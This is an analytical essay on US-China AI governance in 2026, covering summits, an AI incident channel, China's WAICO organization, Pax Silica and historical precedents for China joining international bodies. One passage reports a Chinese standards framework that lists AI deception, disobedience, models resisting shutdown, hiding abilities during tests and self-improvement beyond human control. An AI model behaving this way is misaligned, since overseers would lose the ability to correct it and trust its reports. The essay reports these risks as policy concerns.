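President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not mention AI. It covers new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and American beef. According to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the two presidents agreed to start talks between their governments on AI governance. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) notes that they signed nothing on the subject. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) that there had been little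 progress on AI or export controls. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful, saying that the meeting had put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the talks, which took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had expected the first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, also handle the trade talks. Washington has been negotiating with China about AI through the Treasury, whereas OpenAI's proposals would build an international body around the Commerce Department's CAISI.

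Trump publicly played down the talks while they were under way, as Roytburg (2026) noted at the time in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On September 24, the day he met Xi at the White House, Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's own remarks do not support that description of China's position. He called for AI to remain under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, summarized by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

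The summit did produce one AI measure that both governments confirmed. On September 26 each announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also establishes a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and sets its next exchange for November. The list does not define an incident or require either country to report one, but its terms are the same for both countries and neither has the lead. It also describes the whole relationship as based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", while the White House's summary in May mentioned only fairness and reciprocity.

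The two governments differed even over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the term and attached importance to Trump's use of it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Chinese official accounts have kept using "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that one government can announce more than the other accepted.

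### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19, their third meeting that year. Only American officials have reported the meeting's two best-known results on AI.

According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no guardrails. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that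 the Chinese foreign ministry's version says Trump also called for cooperation, but describes no agreed safety mechanism.

Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on military decisions the next day. He described it in two ways, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes, and then spoke only of major military actions. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. Xinhua's account does not mention military AI.

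Bessent may well be right about the substance, because the understanding fits Xi's repeated calls for human control and extends what China accepted in Lima in 2024. But in Lima both governments published the commitment, so each could hold the other to it. Until a Chinese official confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat it as an American account of a conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a joint text there could show whether China shares that understanding.

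On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety. This suggests that Beijing doesn't require better access to chips before it will discuss AI, at least while the talks commit it to nothing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new restrictions to strain the relationship.

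They also affect what a US-led body could offer. Bessent said the best chip China can buy under license is still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, and that China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own supply. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, Beijing is already giving up considerable computing power to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. An offer of second-tier chips that Washington could later withdraw would then give China little reason to join.

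### Washington's reluctance

The proposals for a US-led body assume that the United States wants to lead one. In Shenzhen, on the same day he spoke of minimum guardrails, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. He accepted, however, that AI had harmful sides that needed careful management.

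His position is consistent with earlier American conduct. Since the start of 2025, the United States has refused to sign the Paris statement, voted against the members of the UN panel and declined to endorse the A Coruña principles. China declined only the A Coruña principles. Based on these answers alone, the United States might seem less likely than China to accept membership in an AI body.

Trump's objection does not rule out every proposal. OpenAI's plan of September 2026 involves voluntary standards that each government could ignore, and Trump might support a body that spreads American rules even though he dislikes global ones. But Forethought's treaty and the agreement by Scher and colleagues would put American developers under international limits, the kind of control he rejected. Beijing, which has seen Congress delay a promised IMF quota for five years, would have even less reason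 to make concessions for a body that the American president might disown.

### Equal settings or a short guest list

China was not invited to the second-day meeting at Bletchley, the founding of the safety institutes' network, or the G7 lunch of June 2026. Its absence from them was therefore not a refusal and shows little about its preferences.

A text's subject and specificity predict China's answers better than the setting does. Beijing tends to sign general statements about civilian AI and to avoid detailed ones about its armed forces. Whether China was invited doesn't fully explain its answers, because it could have endorsed the American declaration on military AI and the Seoul blueprint but declined both. A general preference for the UN doesn't explain them either, because China signed statements at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi and abstained on autonomous weapons inside the UN.

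Some evidence suggests that rank matters as well. China accepted human control of nuclear decisions in a statement with the United States soon after declining a broader text for sixty countries, and the incident channel of 2026 treats the two governments identically. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Wang was asking for a part in writing the rules, a right that a late entrant to a US-led body would lack. But he was publicly stating what China would like, and China might settle for less.

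The network of safety institutes could fairly easily help test whether China would accept a junior role by offering CnAISDA observer status, with access to technical meetings but no say in the network's decisions. If CnAISDA accepted, Beijing would have taken a junior seat in AI for the first time, though one with few burdens. If it refused but asked for full membership, the obstacle would probably be the junior rank. If it refused full membership too, that would suggest Beijing objected to the work itself or to American leadership of it.

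## China's own AI governance proposals and the organization in Shanghai

Since 2023 China has published its own proposals for governing AI, and in July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Beijing asks for equality in its proposals, and WAICO, where it is the leading member, gives some indication of how much equality it grants others when it writes the rules.

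### What Beijing asks for in its own texts

In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's basic text on the subject. In it, China says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that the same rules should apply to everyone. China also opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. Beijing still stands by the text. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) reproduces it as China's submission to a UN commission.

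Taken literally, the Initiative rules out junior membership in any AI body. But Beijing doesn't apply the principle to its own veto in the UN Security Council. Its demand for the right to develop AI is probably firmer. Weighted voting in the IMF didn't stop China from building its economy, but Forethought's plan could stop a Chinese company from training its next model. The Initiative's objection to exclusive groups applies most directly to Chips for Peace and to the G7 coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed, if their members withheld chips from China.

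Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, the same day China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan has thirteen points, on subjects from safety to data centers and data standards (Basu, 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu explained both that afternoon. He said China would respect sovereignty, uphold equality and support countries in cooperating on AI "in light of their respective national conditions" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

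OpenAI's plan of September 2026 would fit that language quite well, because each government could decide which standards to adopt. A binding cap on training would fit less easily. A sovereign state can bind itself by treaty, as China did over chemical weapons, but a government that wanted to refuse a cap could easily cite its "national conditions".

In June 2026, on the day of the G7 lunch, the Chinese government released a white paper titled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. At its launch, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China was speeding up preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). A month later, Xi said in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country (李, 2026, *Xi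 calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials commonly use against American export controls.

Xi wanted governments to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, with an important role for the UN. Beijing has been flexible about that role. In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. The institution it then founded operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes. However, Ma had promised that it would complement the UN's work, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China apparently accepts an organization without a UN charter if China leads it, but this doesn't prove that it would accept one led by the United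 States.

### What 38 governments have signed

Wang Yi signed the agreement founding WAICO on July 16, 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed that day, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes a second ceremony on July 31, at which Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed. By November, 38 countries had signed.

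*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, has the fullest public list of WAICO members. It names 37 countries, of which sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The list includes neither India nor any G7 or European Union country. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half the world's territory and population, but more than a third of that population is in China.

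WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit nonmember states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. It can also set up working groups. The agreement commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter and to safe, fair AI that benefits everyone. Its practical work is mostly about development: training people, matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, and encouraging open-source software. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonizing technical standards and making different countries' systems work together.

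Many of the terms that most affect members' rank are still unclear. SESEC and the Chinese foreign ministry describe the agreement but give no voting rule, budget or way of enforcing decisions, and they do not mention inspections or limits on what members may build. In the summer WAICO was still settling its leadership. Nothing suggests that it could stop a dangerous training run, in China or anywhere else. O'Keefe, Forethought and Scher and colleagues all designed their bodies mainly to control dangerous development, so WAICO is hardly a substitute for them.

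China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, making China the first country to ratify it, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said at a press briefing that China would push to get the organization operating, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Ratifying within four months is a stronger sign of commitment than another speech would have been. But it was also easy, because China wrote the proposal, hosts the headquarters and has accepted no known limits on its own AI developers.

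### Whether China grants the equality it demands

WAICO can be assessed on the same four rights that China might lack in a US-led body. Freedom from one-sided inspection is the simplest to assess, because WAICO apparently inspects nobody.

Neither China nor SESEC has described how votes would be allocated. With one vote per state, China would have one of 38, or 2.6 percent. If the Council decided by consensus, any member could block a decision. If votes were weighted by financial contribution, as in the IMF, China could hold a blocking share or even a majority, because it would probably pay the most. China gave itself a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier body it designed with weighted votes. Accepting a single vote and no veto in WAICO would be the first good evidence that China values equality for others as well as for itself.

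China has been generous with the title of founding member. Guo applied it to all 38 signatories, although nine signed after the July 16 ceremony. Forethought's plan, by contrast, would deny China that title. The title may carry no privileges in WAICO, in which case Beijing gave away very little. But someone in Beijing evidently thought governments would want it, and American negotiators could make the same small concession to China.

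The members' part in writing the rules is harder to judge. Ma promised in 2025 that China would discuss arrangements with interested countries. On July 17, 2026, the day after the signing, China's foreign ministry and main economic planning agency convened the signatories to exchange views on how to build and run the organization, according to 每日新闻摘录's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). The members therefore still had something to decide, but they had already committed to a charter and a headquarters in Shanghai.

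They also depend on China for most of what WAICO can offer. No other member comes close to China in developing advanced AI, and SESEC wonders whether the members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. A member might have a full vote and still follow rules drafted by Chinese engineers. China would face much the same problem in a US-led body that worked through CAISI.

At the conference, Xi pledged 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs for developing countries over five years. Divided equally among just the other 37 WAICO members, the places would come to about 27 per country each year. He also promised to give 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system and to work with regional groups such as the African Union to set up AI application centers. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in his speech for broader access to advanced models and computing power, but Xi's pledges,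 as Xinhua lists them, include no computing power.

China's strongest offer is the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy already running on a user's own computers the way Washington in effect switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, thinks American policy has changed so often that China may look like the more predictable partner. But an August 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post says Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. Basu says that, wherever people use it, a Chinese model may also censor topics such as the right to protest.

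On the available evidence, China offers WAICO's members formal respect and useful services while keeping the leading position for itself. It is probably asking the United States for the same formal respect, but that doesn't mean it would accept the position it gives Laos or Togo. Those countries have no frontier developers, so they give up much less by accepting Chinese leadership than China would by accepting American leadership.

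### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

Pax Silica, the American coalition on AI and chip supply chains, is often contrasted with WAICO. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, called WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). But WAICO probably did not originate as a response, because Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 and Washington launched Pax Silica that December. The American coalition may still have led Beijing to move faster, and it helped China present itself as the more open of the two powers.

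| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | China | United States |
| Start | Proposed July 2025, signed July 2026 | Launched December 2025 |
| Legal form | Treaty, which China ratified first | Nonbinding declaration |
| Members | 38 in November 2026 | About two dozen in August 2026 |
| Main work | Training, technical standards, access to AI | Minerals, chips and other AI supplies |
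| Who may join | Any state | No clear criteria |

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a US-led AI club that exists now, though it concerns supplies rather than safety. Its first signatories were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the Netherlands and Taiwan at first took part only as guests and Germany did not take part at all, although all three matter more to chipmaking than several of the signatories. Forethought would have made the Netherlands and Germany founders because of their importance to chipmaking. CEPA concluded that Washington was rewarding political alignment more than technological importance. If a US-led AI body chose its members the same way, China would not get a high rank on the strength of its large AI industry.

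CEPA also found the members' commitments vague. Washington asked its partners to coordinate their export controls while allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee on the exports. CEPA quotes the analyst Pablo Chavez's summary: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". Beijing would have reason to expect Washington to make similar exceptions for itself in a US-led body with stricter rules.

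In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The draft warned that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner while also signing up for a Chinese initiative. Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter or whether the wording might change first.

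Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. It joined Pax Silica in June, the first Central Asian country to do so, and brought large reserves of critical minerals. In July its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai, where he offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Kazakhstan was therefore seeking more than nominal membership in WAICO. If Washington expelled it from Pax Silica, the coalition would lose some of the minerals it exists to secure. Letting it stay would show other governments that they could join both groups.

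The overlap is wider outside Pax Silica. Brazil and Kenya are founding members of WAICO and also took part in the G7's discussion of a US-led framework. Kenya also has one of the AI safety institutes that OpenAI wants to build on. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions. The signatures in July made that out of date, but Basu was probably right that these governments want help from several powers without adopting any one power's whole view of AI.

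If Washington applied the draft letter's rule to a US-led AI body, China would have to leave WAICO, which it founded and hosts, before it could join. No plausible Chinese government would give up first place in one body for a junior seat in another. China has not faced this choice before, since nobody asked it to leave the IMF or the World Bank when it opened its own bank. An American government that wanted China in its AI body would need to let it remain in WAICO, at least while WAICO mainly trains people and coordinates standards.

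### Replies to Washington and to Amodei

China's embassy in Washington answered the draft letter in mild, familiar terms. It opposed politicizing trade and technology, and a spokesperson said such actions would stifle AI and serve no one. The *Global Times* was far more combative. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quotes Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" and seeking an advantage in AI "via geopolitical containment". He predicted the effort would fail because most countries want room to choose.

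Li Yong's remarks are weak evidence of Chinese policy, because he does not speak for the government and the newspaper's editors chose experts who agreed with each other. Still, a Party newspaper would be unlikely to print the remarks if the leadership objected, so his view is one that Chinese officials can safely hold. In this view, any American-led arrangement that withholds chips from China is an attempt to keep China behind, whatever its sponsors say about safety.

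State media can also make one statement look like several. On November 9, Guo said that ratifying the WAICO agreement reflected China's "sincere willingness and firm commitment" to setting up the organization. Six days later, a commentary in 经济日报, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), repeated the phrase almost word for word and added that developing countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance. The commentary shows that officials want to publicize this message, but it is not independent evidence that they believe it.

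Guo also answered Amodei, who in September 2026 published an essay about the dangers of AI and called for a slowdown. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, says the essay presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. On September 14, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance. As a foreign ministry spokesman, he was giving the government's position that day, so his statement is stronger evidence than an expert's opinion in a newspaper. But spokesmen answer foreign critics every week, and these replies commit their government to very little.

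By "fearmongering," Guo might have meant that Amodei exaggerated the danger, or only that he had used it to cast China as the enemy. The second reading fits better with Beijing's other actions that month. China's own standards body published a document describing several of the same dangers, and within two weeks Beijing and Washington announced their channel for AI incidents. Amodei had also wanted to keep China out of the coalition he proposed at the G7 in June. A Chinese official who remembered that, even one who agreed about the risks, would have good reason to distrust a slowdown he proposed. Beijing might be more receptive if the offer put limits on American companies first and left out the language of democracies against autocracies.

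### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Some senior Chinese officials have said publicly that AI could escape human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements and those of Chinese scientists. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement between the United States and China, wants Americans to believe that Beijing would negotiate. It chose encouraging statements, as the title indicates, so the collection cannot show how common such views are in the Chinese government.

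The most authoritative of these statements comes from Xi. In Shanghai he called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Xinhua's English summary of the speech reduces this to making AI "secure and controllable", which sounds much less alarmed. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) found a similar worry in a July 8 speech to Chinese scientists, in which Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium, a firm that analyzes Chinese policy, thought he had moved from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it already was. Xi had less reason to impress foreigners in that speech than in Shanghai, so it is better evidence of what he thinks.

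Other officials have said more about the danger than about what to do about it. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to asking for binding cooperation. At Davos in January 2025, he warned against "reckless competition among countries" and said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. But none of the officials MIRI quotes offers to limit the size of Chinese training runs or to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data center. Without such an offer, it is hard to tell whether their statements are a negotiating position or a general wish.

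TC260, the committee that sets China's main standards for cybersecurity and AI, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. The framework says that AI has shown a trend toward "recursive self-improvement" and that the pace might exceed human control. It lists deception and deliberate disobedience among the risks of models, and covers companies' reports of models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities during tests. Engineers and regulators use the committee's work, so the concern has reached the people who would have to write Chinese rules. OpenAI's plan of the same month put recursive self-improvement first among the subjects for international standards. The two sides could therefore start technical talks from a shared list of problems, even if they disagreed about who should lead.

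China and the US might not mean the same thing by control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. A Party that worries about losing control of AI has a strong motive to restrain its own developers and an equally strong motive to keep foreign inspectors away from them. Beijing could therefore be sincere about the danger and still prefer two national systems of control, with some communication between them, to a joint body that could overrule it.

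Chinese scientists are often blunter than officials. Andrew Yao, a leader of CnAISDA, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. In April 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue Lan, another CnAISDA leader, said on the same panel that existing AI agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

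How much these statements reveal about policy depends on how freely the speakers can talk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the blog Logogram, argues that prominent people sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. But where the leadership has not yet decided on a policy, intellectuals have considerable leeway, so their statements are some guide to their own views. The essay adds that some experts may plausibly speak about safety partly to join an international circle of farsighted scientists. Yi Zeng's signature on a pause letter is difficult to explain as an official message, because Beijing has never endorsed a pause, so it is good evidence of his own views but poor evidence of Beijing's.

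Singer and colleagues, in their 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA, judged that Chinese leaders were more immediately concerned with using AI to stimulate economic growth than with its catastrophic risks. Xi's speeches of July 2026 suggest that their concern may have shifted somewhat toward the risks. A law or order that made Chinese developers pause a model they considered profitable would be much better evidence of such a shift than any speech, because the government would have to give up some of the growth it wants.

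Chinese and American experts have kept talking in unofficial meetings. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, says the discussions cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and range from agreeing on terms to possible trust-building measures. The institute's field depends on such talks, so it may overrate their importance. But Chinese arms-control experts argued for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty for several years before the leadership agreed, and their views were a better guide to later policy than the official statements of the time. The scientists who now worry about AI could have a similar influence, especially if a serious incident made their warnings harder to ignore.

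## Which terms separate the acceptances from the refusals

The table compares nine occasions when China decided whether to join a body or treaty designed mainly by others. The last column covers only the other members' promises to China. The table omits the space station and the Missile Technology Control Regime because their members never offered China a place.

| Decision | Gain from joining | Outside option | Formal rank | One-sided duties | Expiry dates | Taiwan | Promises to China |
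|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963: refused | Almost none | Test its first bomb in the open air | Same rules for all | None in the text | None | Not the main issue | No deal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: refused | Legal standing as a nuclear power | Keep its bomb without signing | Upper tier | None | None | Not the main issue | No deal |
| Intelsat, 1977: joined | Part ownership and a vote | Rent circuits as a customer | Tiny share on the board, equal vote elsewhere | None | None | Taipei left first | Kept |
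| IMF and World Bank, 1980: joined | Loans and advice | Modernize more slowly | Original member without a veto | None | None | Beijing took its seat | Kept, but a larger quota came five years late |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992: joined | Respectability and nuclear trade | Growing isolation | Upper tier | None | None | Not the main issue | Rank kept |
| WTO, 2001: joined | Secure export markets | Yearly review in Washington | Equal vote | Many | 2008 to 2016 for most limits on exports | Entered after China | Mostly kept, dumping clause disputed |
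| Galileo, 2003: joined | Technology and contracts | BeiDou | Junior, without the encrypted signal | European veto over some exports | None, but three months' notice to leave | Not an issue | Seat lost in 2006 |
| ITER, 2006: joined | All the project's research | Smaller Chinese reactors | Equal to all but the host | None | 35-year agreement | Not an issue | Kept, but years late |
| Three-way nuclear limits, 2020 and 2026: refused | Little | Build more warheads | One of three great powers | None in the text, but inspection is riskiest for China | None offered | Arms sales ended earlier talks | No deal |

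Formal rank does not explain what China accepted and what it refused. China took a low rank in Intelsat, the IMF and Galileo, but stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years although it qualified for the upper tier. One-sided duties don't explain it either, because China accepted the heaviest ones in the table when it joined the WTO.

A better explanation is that China joined only arrangements that left it free to build what it wanted. It launched its own communications satellites after entering Intelsat, enlarged its arsenal inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and developed BeiDou and its own fusion machines alongside the European projects. It refused the 1963 test ban and the three-way limits, which would have stopped or slowed a weapons program that Beijing considered unfinished.

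The refusal of 1968 fits this explanation less well, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty put no limit on China's arsenal. All three refusals concern nuclear weapons, so Beijing might be cautious about those weapons and more willing to accept limits in other fields. But China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, once it had finished its own tests, which suggests that when a limit takes effect matters more than the field it applies to.

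Taiwan is a separate condition. Whatever the other terms, Beijing has not accepted a place beside a Taiwan with the standing of a state.

Nine decisions are too few to settle much, and they are not independent of one another. China joined the IMF and the WTO as part of the same policy of economic reform. All six acceptances fall between 1977 and 2006, when China was much poorer, so they may reflect the period, and Xi Jinping might have refused. Under Xi, China did become a shareholder in the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in January 2016, with about 0.1 percent of the capital. But that stake cost little and restricted nothing, so it is poor evidence of how China would respond to a body with power over its laboratories.

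### Invest, hold up or accept

*Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (Kastner, Pearson and Rector 2016) offers a theory that explains many of these decisions without reference to national humiliation. It argues that China's conduct depends on how well China could do without an international arrangement and whether the arrangement could work without China. If China would do badly without it, China invests, paying and making concessions to keep the arrangement going. If China would do well enough without it and the others can manage alone, China accepts the arrangement and leaves the effort to them. If China would do well enough without it but the others cannot manage alone, China holds the arrangement up, threatening to withhold its support until it gets better terms.

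"Accept" in this theory therefore means something close to free riding, which a country can do as a member or from outside. Kastner and colleagues tested the theory on North Korea's nuclear program and on financial regulation. Their 2020 book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism*, added Central Asia and climate change, and found that China moved from accepting to holding up in finance and, in the climate talks, from holding up to investing. A country's strategy can change within one field as its alternatives change.

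The three-way nuclear talks fit the theory very well. China can keep building warheads if it stays out, and the United States cannot have a three-way treaty without it, so China can set conditions for joining. By Trump's account, it demanded that the United States cut 2,000 warheads. The WTO also fits. Chinese exporters faced quotas and a yearly review in Washington while China was outside the organization, and China made large concessions to join. In the IMF, China was too small in 1980 to hold anything up, but by 2006 it could obstruct a review of its currency for years.

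The theory does not explain Intelsat well. China could rent circuits at the same price as members, and nobody needed its 23 circuits, so under the theory it should have remained a customer. It joined for a vote and for recognition as the only China, neither of which is part of the theory. The theory also fits Galileo badly. BeiDou satellites were already in orbit and Europe could manage without Chinese help, yet China pledged €200 million and let a European authority block some of its exports. A defender of the theory could call this nearly free riding because China paid only €5 million in cash, but if a pledge of that size counts as free riding, it is hard to say what evidence could prove the theory wrong. The theory fits the later dispute over frequencies better, because Europe then needed China's agreement and waited years for it.

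For AI, the prediction depends on the body's purpose. Nobody can limit dangerous training worldwide without China, and China has alternatives, so the theory predicts a holdup, in which Beijing negotiates but demands large concessions before signing. If the body only shares chips and models among allies, it can work without China, and Beijing would stay out, copy whatever standards it found useful, and keep building its own systems.

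America's alternatives matter too. The Graduate Institute's *E-book of the Week* (2020) describes the first factor as a balance between the rising power's alternatives and those of the established powers. If Washington can also do well without an agreement, as Trump seems to think, Beijing gains little by threatening to stay out. Wang and Sampson (2021), in *China's approach to global economic governance*, expected China to keep combining cooperation in multilateral bodies with bilateral and regional alternatives. China is doing so in AI through the organization in Shanghai and the direct talks with Washington.

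### A condition for joining

The theory leaves out trust and status, but a simple condition can include them. China gains by joining if

p × V − C − S > O

where V is the value of the access that the sponsors promise, p is the chance that they honor the promise, C is the cost of complying with the rules, S is the cost of lower status, and O is the value of staying out.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that V is 100, C is 20, S is 10 and O is 30. China then needs p to be above 60 percent, because at 60 percent joining is worth 60 − 20 − 10 = 30, the same as staying out. If China puts p at 80 percent, joining is worth 50, so it should join.

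Now suppose some sponsors are reliable and keep a promise of access 95 percent of the time, while others keep it only 35 percent of the time. Beijing cannot tell which kind it faces but puts the chance that its sponsor is reliable at 75 percent. That gives the 80 percent chance above that the promise is kept (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35). Then the sponsor takes away a seat, as the Europeans did in Galileo. Because an unreliable sponsor is thirteen times as likely to do this, Beijing now sees only a 19 percent chance that its sponsor is reliable and a 46 percent chance that it will keep its next promise. Joining is now worth about 16, so China should stay out.

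| Situation | Chance of access | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 50 | 30 | Join |
| After one broken promise | 46% | 16 | 30 | Stay out |
| Broken promise, but no loss of status | 46% | 26 | 30 | Stay out |
| Broken promise, with an embargo on nonmembers | 46% | 16 | 10 | Join |

With these numbers, an embargo would make up for the lost trust because it makes staying out worse, but a founder's title would not. An embargo also gives China a stronger reason to build its own chips, and once it has them, staying out becomes attractive again.

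Europe took away China's seat in Galileo, so that episode is weaker evidence of how Washington would act. A more relevant case is the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes "a major panic" about the order among AI thinkers outside the United States, many of them in allied countries. A Chinese official would hardly expect better treatment than an ally got.

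The condition also understates the risk of becoming dependent. If China let its own chip industry decline after joining, a cutoff would leave it worse off than if it had never joined. If that loss were 40, p would have to be above 71 percent instead of 60. Beijing could avoid the loss by continuing to fund its own chip industry after joining, as it kept building BeiDou while it was in Galileo.

### China's position in late 2026

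In 2001, when China joined the WTO, its economy was about 4 percent of the world's at market exchange rates and an eighth the size of America's. It is now about a sixth of the world's and more than three fifths the size of America's. China needed foreign markets then much more than it needs the members of any AI body today.

China's AI models are also close behind America's. Scher and colleagues put the gap at about six months in 2025, and many of the best Chinese models are free to download. Washington is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the Reuters report *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026), which suggests that American companies are already using them.

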